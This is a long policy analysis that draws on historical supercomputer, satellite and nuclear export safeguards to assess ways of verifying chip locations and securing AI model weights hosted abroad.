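In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors (hidden ways into a computer system) in its H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches (ways to shut a chip down remotely), and argued that building them in would help hackers. Foreign buyers similarly worry that a channel that reports a chip's location to an American company might one day do more than report location.

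The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, replies that measuring a signal's travel time gives nobody access to the data on the chip. It says the software would be transparent and under the owner's control, and would use the same secure channels Nvidia already uses for remote attestation. It estimates that the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km), too coarse to reveal much about a data centre whose address is usually public anyway.

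This is a good answer to the claim that location checks need a back door. A reply to a landmark reveals which chip sent it and roughly how far away the chip is, and an outside expert could confirm that the software sends nothing else. But any new software can contain mistakes, and the June text directs the department to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

The bill does not ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety, which supports it, says that it prohibits such vulnerabilities. The June text provides only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged, and a later Congress could still require these features.

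In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that a stricter bill would follow in the new year. It would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the licence would be verified before a chip could connect. A ministry in Jakarta that accepts location checks in 2027 therefore can't be sure that Washington won't later ask for control over whether the ministry's chips run. The ministry could ask for a written promise that tracking will not lead to remote shut-off, but a promise from one administration may not bind the next.

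### What a chip's location leaves out

Scott told the December hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check because nobody has moved them. A government that only tracks chips may push Chinese customers from smuggling to renting, since renting becomes more attractive as smuggling gets harder.

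Finding out who is using a chip requires checking the cloud company's customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors also examine how much computing capacity a cloud company supplies to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective and relatively intrusive. A Malaysian cloud company that combined such audits with location checks could show that its chips were in Malaysia and that no single customer had rented enough of them to train a large model. The company would still find it hard to prove that several small customers were not working for the same Chinese firm.

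A chip's location also doesn't show what it is running. The same chip could be serving a hospital, writing malware or training a model on answers copied from Claude, and its replies to the landmark would look the same in each case.

The greatest risk to a developer hosting its model abroad is theft of the model's weights, which can happen without any chip being moved. If an insider copies the decrypted weights onto a portable drive, the chips still match the register and respond to location checks on time.

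## Export conditions on supercomputers, chip factories and satellites

Since the 1980s, the US government has let some foreign buyers get sensitive equipment if they accept security conditions. It began with supercomputers, which can forecast the weather but also simulate a nuclear explosion. Later it applied similar conditions to chip factories in China and to satellites launched on foreign rockets.

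### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

In 1984 the two main makers of supercomputers, the United States and Japan, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, an older Western agreement already covered the Soviet bloc, so this one was meant for everyone else. A buyer that one country refused could no longer simply order from the other.

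The White House's June 1991 *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Sales to many friendly countries would become simpler. Countries of concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have to accept strict safeguards, and the two governments would consult each other before each sale to them.

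The United States and Japan each relied on the other to enforce the rules. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) reports that American manufacturers complained that Japan was laxer. Johnston nevertheless judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s, for reasons that have little to do with diplomacy. The machines were huge, their makers built very few, and buyers needed the maker's help for years, so it was hard to acquire a machine secretly and even harder to run it.

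The two countries came to disagree about how strict to be, with the United States, the larger seller, pushing for looser rules. In 1993 it raised its own threshold to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its threshold only to 1,500. The State Department later proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted a threshold the department liked, according to a memo quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*.

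The shared controls on supercomputers still had some effect in 1998. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to America's, and that countries of concern could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions. American and Chinese AI developers have no such arrangement, so a customer that fails an American developer's checks can download a Chinese model instead.

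### The Cray sold to India for weather forecasting

India wanted a supercomputer to predict the monsoon. Many officials in Washington disliked the idea because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union.

The United States and India spent a year deadlocked over safeguards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that the United States had apparently stopped insisting on American operators and surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. The countries signed an agreement in October 1987, days before India's prime minister visited Washington. One of the safeguards was to sell India a weaker machine. India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, at $20 million, according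 to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

The Cray went to India's national centre for medium-range weather forecasting, which dates its dedication to March 1989 (NCMRWF). *Fray over Cray*, by Martin and Raghuram, states that the machine was under direct US security until 1994. This is hard to reconcile with the concession reported in 1986, unless the final terms were stricter or the Americans guarded the machine without operating it.

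Whoever controlled access to the Cray seems to have enforced the restrictions. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to use the machine for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The Washington Post's Stuart Auerbach retold the episode in a 1993 article, which *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints. Cray, which wanted to sell more machines, cited the story as proof that the safeguards worked. But the story began as an Indian complaint about American highhandedness, and the people complaining had no reason to flatter Cray. The episode shows only that the centre refused at least one forbidden use.

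A second sale failed after Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The American and Indian governments then argued for two years about how to keep it from being used for weapons work. According to *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993), the United States proposed stationing Cray's representatives at the institute, and India balked. India withdrew in December 1992. By then the design was so old that Cray could find no other buyer, so it used the machine to test spare parts.

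India spent about $10 million building its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors. Its makers sold it for $350,000 to customers including two research institutes in Russia. Cray's trade director complained that Washington had created a competitor, but Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, argued that if India had to build its own machine, the policy of making a Cray hard to buy had worked.

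The evidence partly supports each of them. India introduced the Param in October 1991, more than a year before the Bangalore deal collapsed, so the collapse can't have caused it, although the earlier licensing battles probably did. The Param was harder to use than a Cray. A former Param engineer, by then working for Cray's new owner, said the machine gave inexact results on the weather centre's programs. The head of the computer division at India's main nuclear research centre still wanted a Cray for high-speed work, despite having a home-made machine. Refusal therefore seems to have delayed and inconvenienced India while helping to start an industry that the United States could not control.

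### Machines that reached weapons laboratories

In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the rules and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. A civilian customer there could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but a military customer needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. The seller had to decide whether a customer was civilian or military. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in 1995 and 42 in 1997.

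About a year later, in February 1997, Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought several American supercomputers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence. The company said the Russians had told it the machines were for environmental science, and that it had not known the customer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, was the laboratory under another name. Johnston notes that a 1995 Commerce Department handbook listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility and that the institute's own website described the same work.

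IBM machines reached a second Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations in July 1998 and paid $8.5 million, the largest fine the law allowed. The United States demanded the computers back, but after two years of talks Russia moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

A weapons research institute run by the Chinese army obtained a Sun Microsystems computer, allegedly from one of Sun's distributors in Hong Kong. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997, but a copied set of model weights could not be recovered this way.

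Sellers often did not know who their customers were. GAO found that one company's records named only a reseller, and the company could not identify the reseller's customers. The one possible diversion that inspectors found the following year also involved a distributor. AI developers face a similar problem with account resellers, although an account is easier to pass on than a large computer.

Buyers could also get around the limits by upgrading machines after purchase. Johnston cites reports from June 1997 that Chinese customers bought machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the threshold, and then added processor boards. When GAO asked federal agencies about this a year later, they offered no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded a machine illegally, but they had inspected very few machines in China.

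### The inspections Congress required

Congress responded in November 1997 with two rules for computers above 2,000 MTOPS going to tier 3 countries. Sellers had to notify the government before each sale, and five agencies had ten days to object. After delivery, the Commerce Department had to do an end-use check on every machine.

The advance notice worked as Congress intended. In reviewing proposed sales, the government could draw on intelligence that computer companies did not have. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 proposed sales in the first 13 months. The agencies let 828 go ahead and required licence applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, denied six and returned the other 79 without a decision, which in practice stopped those sales. Nine of the 101 customers had already received a powerful computer without a licence under the earlier rules.

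The inspections went much worse. These are the figures for machines exported in the law's first year:

| Country | Machines exported | Machines checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Fourteen others | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

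China had refused all such visits until June 1998, when it signed a non-binding arrangement with the Commerce Department. It still refused inspections of the 105 machines that had arrived earlier. Another 82 arrived after the arrangement without the Chinese end-user certificate that visits required. Commerce did not tell American sellers to get one until January 1999, when it published the rule.

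Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favourable. That figure excluded the worst result, in which its inspectors found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military customer. Commerce was still investigating, so it counted that check as incomplete.

The delays continued, and in January 2002 a senior Commerce official told Congress that about 700 inspections were outstanding, although some were for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. USINFO (2002) reports that American officials in China had not inspected any chip-making equipment.

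Inspectors also made few visits to check on other controlled goods. Over three years Commerce approved 26,340 licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004). Nearly 7,700 were for countries of concern, where inspectors made 428 checks, or about one for every 18 licences, as the Arms Control Association reported. Of these checks, 325 were favourable (FreightWaves). An unfavourable result doesn't necessarily mean the goods were diverted, but about a quarter of checks is a lot. GAO found that the results had little influence on later licensing decisions, so a buyer who failed a check had less to fear than the rules suggested.

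### Proving what a computer is used for

Even a completed inspection confirmed little more than that the computer was in the right building. The inspectors had no special training in computers, and officials from the national laboratories told GAO in 1998 that it is easy to hide what a computer is doing. To find out, experts would have had to go through the machine's internal records, which GAO called costly and intrusive.

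On paper the conditions went much further. Buyers in tier 3 who needed a licence had to sign a security safeguard plan. The standard version, as the Commerce Department's export control bureau published it after a 2006 revision in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, commits the buyer to:

- use the computer only for approved purposes, and never for nuclear weapons or missiles
- keep it in a secure building, under round-the-clock security monitoring
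- approve each user, and remove any program that breaks the terms
- keep usage logs for at least two years and show them to American officials on request
- accept inspections at short notice, including analysis of the programs it has run
- ask permission before moving the machine, upgrading it or letting anyone use it remotely

A developer hosting a model abroad could adopt this list almost unchanged. But GAO found in 1998 that officials were not using the powers such conditions gave them. Commerce staff said they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, had never made a short-notice visit, and did no remote monitoring. They considered these tasks the seller's job. In 2004, GAO reported that inspectors often did not know which conditions applied to the item they were checking.

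In 1991 the American and Russian academies of sciences jointly made a more ambitious suggestion, that US officials be allowed to monitor detailed logs from American supercomputers in Russia. A developer that serves a model through an API already has such logs, so it starts from a better position than the inspectors did.

Britain, France and Germany did not admit American inspectors either, but checked the machines themselves and sent Washington the results. GAO recorded no American complaint about this. The arrangement is a useful precedent for governments that dislike foreign inspectors, although all three countries were close American allies.

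### How fast the limits went out of date

The performance limits kept having to rise because ordinary computers caught up with them. This was the level above which a civilian customer in a tier 3 country needed a licence:

| Year of announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. By 2004 new desktop computers could reach between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so some would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules.

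The law on inspections changed more slowly. Congress had written an inspection threshold of 2,000 MTOPS into the statute, and an increase in the notification level took six months to come into force. According to BIS, chipmakers planned to sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000. Commerce warned that it would soon be impossible to visit every machine the law covered. GAO replied that Commerce had no analysis showing when this would happen. In October 1999, however, Congress let the inspection threshold rise along with the notification level.

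Commerce had based the 1996 limits largely on a Stanford University study, which concluded that exports of computers below certain speeds could no longer be controlled. GAO objected that the study gave no data to support this, and that nobody had assessed what China or India could do with such computers. But the study was right that computer exports were becoming harder to control. Customers could also link many small computers to do the work of a large one, as India had, and a limit on single machines doesn't prevent that.

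An assurance tied to a fixed level of computing power or model ability would also become outdated. An agreement that covers "the strongest model available" stays current longer than one that sets a numerical threshold, but someone has to keep deciding which model is the strongest.

### Validated end users in China

In 2007 the Commerce Department tried approving customers instead of shipments. Under its Validated End-User programme, it investigated a company in China once and then let American suppliers send that company specified goods without a licence for each order. In return, the company agreed to let American officials review its records and visit its sites on request. eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program* explains that these reviews and visits replaced the usual check after each delivery.

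The first five companies had received 18% of all licensed American exports to China in 2006, so the programme seemed likely to matter. But by June 2008 only one of the three approved chip companies had received anything through it, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*. The United States had also started the programme before agreeing with China on site visits, and the Chinese government then asked it to approve no more companies until they had settled the terms. GAO recommended suspending the programme. The Washington Times (2008) obtained a draft regulation to suspend it, but the programme survived.

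Validated status became much more important after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had large factories there that depended on American tools. The status let them keep importing equipment without applying for a license each time.

On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end this status for the Korean companies' plants, and a few days later TSMC said its Nanjing factory would lose it too. The changes took effect on 31 December. The department objected that the companies had a privilege American chipmakers lacked, but it did not accuse the companies of diverting anything. It said it intended to license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. The companies received annual licences for 2026.

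So the factories kept operating, but on permission that lasts a year instead of indefinitely. As far as anyone has publicly said, the companies had met the conditions, but this did not protect them from a change of policy. Chip factories and data centres both take years to pay for themselves, so a country offered the similar status that the United States later created for AI data centres should look closely at how that status can end.

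### American satellites on foreign rockets

Launching a satellite from another country puts finished American technology near foreign engineers for several weeks. The United States signed its first technology safeguards agreement in 1988, with China. Under these agreements, the satellite travels in sealed containers and stays in areas that the host's staff can't enter without permission, and American monitors watch it until launch. This is physically simpler than guarding a data centre, because the satellite soon leaves.

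The best-known failures of the satellite export conditions involved companies sharing technical analysis with China after failed launches, not anyone entering restricted areas. After a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Hughes exploded in January 1995, Hughes discussed the causes with Chinese engineers. Another Chinese rocket crashed in February 1996 with a satellite from Loral. Insurers wanted an independent explanation before covering the next launch, and a review committee led by Loral sent its findings to the Chinese side. Neither company had the required State Department licence. The fear was that advice on making a satellite launcher reliable would also improve ballistic missiles.

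McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that the allegations against the two companies led the House of Representatives to set up an investigative panel known as the Cox Committee. Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled munitions and required Defense Department monitors at foreign launches, at the exporter's expense. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

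Everyone involved had an honest reason to talk, since the customer and the insurer both wanted the customer's next satellite to reach orbit. An engineer sent to fix a failing model in a foreign data centre would be under the same pressure to talk, so a hosting agreement should specify in advance what the developer's staff may discuss when something breaks.

More recent agreements mostly cover American rockets and satellites launched from a partner's territory. New Zealand signed one in 2016, Brazil in 2019, Britain in 2020 and Australia in 2023. Brazil had signed an earlier version in 2000, but its Congress never approved it, partly because members objected to areas on Brazilian soil that Americans would control. Congress did approve the 2019 agreement. The Brazilian government wanted business for its underused launch site at Alcântara, and almost any satellite it might launch contained American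 parts.

### Which conditions held

The weather centre's Cray has the best record of any of these exports. It was one machine with one permitted use, and guards on site could turn people away before they ran anything. Inspectors who came months later, if at all, could only confirm that a machine was still there. For a hosted model, approved software and expiring keys can do some of the guards' work on every request, but these controls would not have detected a missile engineer using the weather centre's password.

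Permission to inspect was useful only if the seller obtained it before delivery. Once the 187 uninspected machines had arrived in China without a workable inspection arrangement, the United States could withhold only the next sale. The validated end-user programme repeated that mistake nine years later. A country that wants to be trusted with a model's weights can settle the inspection terms, and perhaps pass them through its parliament, before it asks for the model.

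Conditions that affected sovereignty were the hardest to agree on. India refused to host resident Cray staff and lost the second supercomputer. Brazil took 19 years to accept American-controlled areas. Both refusals had drawbacks, but a government may reasonably decide to accept those drawbacks.

India would not have got its first Cray supercomputer without good safeguards, but it also had to accept a weaker model, and the timing of a prime minister's visit probably sped up the deal. Access widened much more between 1996 and 2002, when the US government stopped requiring licences for most customers. It did this because the computers had become too common to control, and buyers' assurances had little to do with it.

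## Nuclear supply in exchange for inspection

Governments have traded nuclear supply for inspection since the 1950s. A state that lets inspectors try to account for all the nuclear material in the country can buy reactors, fuel and training from abroad. These inspections are broader than the American checks on exported supercomputers, in which officials visited one machine at a time and did not always visit. The nuclear arrangement has failed several times, and governments have repaired parts of it.

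### The bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. In return, the states that already had them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes this exchange as a possible model for AI.

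The IAEA calls its inspection system safeguards. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. Most are comprehensive, meaning they cover all the material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities, whoever supplied it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept inspection only of particular items. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors.

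### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The two materials that matter most for making a nuclear bomb are enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for reactor fuel, or to about 90% for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a state can extract it from the used fuel by reprocessing.

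The state begins by declaring its nuclear sites and how much material each one holds. Each site keeps records of its material, and inspectors compare them with what they can count, weigh and sample. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

The basic sum is:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

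If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 250 kg and ends with 447 kg, then 3 kg is missing. That may be theft, but it may also be plutonium stuck in the pipes or an error in weighing.

The IAEA decides how much missing material matters by using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* explains. A second goal sets how soon inspectors should notice an abrupt diversion. These are the standard goals, from an older edition of the IAEA's glossary held by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC:

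| Material | Significant quantity | Detect within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The time limits roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the secret workshops and tested the bomb's other components. The agency can take longer in countries where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work.

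Measuring plutonium is a poor way to detect theft at the largest plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error is 80 kg. That is ten times the "significant quantity" of 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb, so a thief could take that much without the accounts revealing it. Inspectors at these plants have to rely on cameras, seals and a constant presence. The think tank FDD (2017) points out that missing the inspection goal is not itself evidence of diversion.

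### India's test and the suppliers' group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both on India's promise of peaceful use. No IAEA inspectors were checking the reactor. India described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion", so it could maintain that it had kept its promise. A customer's promise to use an AI model only for "defensive" security work could fail in the same way if nobody defines "defensive".

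Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first common export conditions in 1978. A buyer had to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, accept safeguards on what it bought, guard it, and ask before passing it on. In 1992 the group agreed to supply non-nuclear-weapon states only if they accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. The conditions for enrichment and reprocessing technology are even stricter, according to War on the Rocks.

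The group's rules are not legally binding, and each government enforces them on its own exporters. The rules still make it harder for a buyer to play one supplier against another.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. After the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered the programme. In June that year, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks hauling away enrichment equipment.

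The inspectors had done roughly what the agreement required, but in practice that meant checking declared material. To address this, in 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. A state that adopts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work.

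By June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, but signing one does not immediately clear a country. In 2024, 137 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement, according to a table from Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. In 61 others, it found no diversion of declared material but was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

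Inspectors also need leads. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that their discoveries in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A state can also end its cooperation. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Iran is the current case. The IAEA (2025) reported that it stopped verification there when Israel began its attacks in June 2025. Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At that level the stock would contain

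440 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has verified since then where it is. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites in November 2026.

Iran replied that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the IAEA to protect what the agency learned. A host may refuse even a neutral inspector if it believes the findings will reach an enemy.

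### What different buyers had to promise

American companies can't export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until the two governments have a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine guarantees that the law normally requires. The buyer must, for example, keep everything it receives out of military use and under safeguards permanently. It needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material. If the buyer tests a bomb or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the material and equipment back, along with any plutonium they produced.

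Signing such an agreement doesn't guarantee trade, because each export still needs its own authorisation. Congress approved an agreement with China in 1985 but blocked licences until the president certified peaceful use. It then suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, so the agreement didn't take practical effect until 1998.

Beyond the legal minimum, the terms vary a great deal:

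| Buyer | Enrichment | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Banned | Additional Protocol in force before any nuclear exports |
| India, 2008 | India keeps its own plants, including military ones | Civilian sites that India lists |
| Saudi Arabia, signed 2026 | Possible after a two-year joint study | A bilateral arrangement instead of the Additional Protocol |

The UAE accepted the strictest terms, giving up both enrichment and reprocessing. If it breaks that promise, the United States can end cooperation and reclaim its exports. In January 2010, a month after the agreement took effect, the UAE announced that a South Korean company would build four reactors, and all four were running by 2024. The UAE had planned to buy its fuel abroad anyway, so it gave up little in the short term, and its promise removed much of the concern about a weapons programme.

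The UAE's promise on enrichment was enough to get the agreement through, even though some members of Congress objected that traders were moving sensitive goods through the UAE to Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, the UAE had passed an export control law in 2007 but had not issued the detailed rules by mid-2010.

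The UAE's agreement also lets it ask for talks on amending its terms if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East more favourable ones. An early customer for restricted AI models could ask for the same clause.

India gave up much less. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule that required inspection of all nuclear material. India agreed to separate its civilian and military sites, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. The United States also agreed in advance to let India reprocess used fuel, provided that India first built a new plant under IAEA safeguards.

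Critics argued that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, and that the exception rewarded a country for refusing to join the treaty. Pakistan wanted the same treatment and did not get it. Defenders answered that India would keep its weapons whatever suppliers did, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting a handful. They also pointed to India's record of not selling weapons technology to others. Both views fit what happened, since more of India's reactors came under inspection while its military programme continued without it. American sellers benefited less from the exception than they had hoped. By 2025 they had built no reactors in India under it, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

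The Saudi agreement has reopened the argument. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) objects that it could permit enrichment up to 20% in a country whose leaders have threatened to acquire a bomb if Iran does. The substitute inspections also appear to cover only sites involved in American cooperation. Menton (2026) concedes in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that only two of the 26 American agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the "gold standard" of no enrichment plus the Additional Protocol. Supporters add that Saudi Arabia could otherwise buy from China or Russia, which have historically asked for fewer assurances.

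Saudi Arabia and Egypt consider the strict standard unfair. According to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, they object that Arab countries must give up enrichment while suppliers tolerate Israel's arsenal and once accepted some Iranian enrichment.

The day after his energy secretary signed the deal, President Trump added a condition unrelated to inspection. He said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Davenport reports in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) that this put the deal's future in doubt. The text sent to Congress contains no such condition, and AGSI expected the agreement to take effect in December (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). A buyer's security promises affect the terms it gets, but so do its political importance and the other suppliers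 it could turn to.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A country that gives up enrichment depends on others for fuel. The IAEA therefore keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, enough to power a large city for about three years. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* describes the reserve partly as a way to dissuade countries from building their own enrichment plants.

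A member state can ask to buy from the bank when exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a power plant and the state can't get uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and comply with it. The IAEA's Director General decides whether the request meets criteria that the agency's 35-country board has approved, and keeps the board informed. The supplier that cut the country off has no veto over this decision, though its government may sit on the board. According to the IAEA, a country can buy from the bank without giving up its right to enrich uranium.

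The bank began operating in 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports a later statement by the plant that nobody had ever requested the uranium. That could be good news, since a reserve of last resort should rarely be needed while the market works, but it leaves the bank untested in a crisis. The bank stores uranium as a chemical compound, so another company would still have to make it into fuel rods that fit the buyer's reactor. The evidence that the bank discourages enrichment is also weak, because Saudi Arabia kept asking for enrichment after it opened.

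### Where the comparison with AI works and fails

Nuclear accounting detects theft by finding that material is missing. If someone takes 3 kg of plutonium, the closing stock is 3 kg short. This method would not detect the theft of a model's weights, even with daily inspections, because someone can copy the weights and leave the developer's original in place.

Detection also has to be much faster for model weights than for plutonium. The IAEA can take a month because a state needs time to turn plutonium into a bomb, but a thief with enough suitable chips could be running stolen weights the same day. Limiting how much data can leave a data centre partly makes up for this by slowing the theft.

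*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" must resolve this kind of difference or it will copy the institution without the knowledge it depends on. The IAEA has also had trouble with enforcement, as critics point out. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Inspection explains only part of that restraint, since alliances and the cost of a bomb also contributed.

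Defenders of the comparison usually look for something else to count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for AI rules that need enforcement and inspection. It focuses on computing power, and advanced chips are scarce physical objects that can be registered. An inspector could reasonably treat a missing rack of chips like missing uranium. But Iraq's declared material was also in order, and a perfect register of declared chips would not reveal a secret data centre using smuggled ones.

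*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes logs of who accessed and used a model as the counterpart of nuclear material accounts. The proposal is most convincing for models served through an API, because the developer can record every request. It is much less convincing for a disconnected copy in a foreign data centre, where the host might tamper with the logs.

Another defence is that safeguards began with a narrow scope and grew. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Governments extended them over decades, often after a failure. This history is a good answer to people who dismiss a modest first agreement on AI as too weak. But the inspectors of the 1960s at least measured the right material, and AI models may improve too quickly for rules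 that take decades to mature.

The UAE's bargain applies to AI better than nuclear material accounting does. The UAE got nuclear electricity without the plants that could make bomb material, and a country can similarly use a model through an API without holding the weights. Giving up the weights removes less risk than giving up those plants, though, because nobody can make a bomb out of electricity, but a customer can use a model's answers in a cyberattack or to train a competitor.

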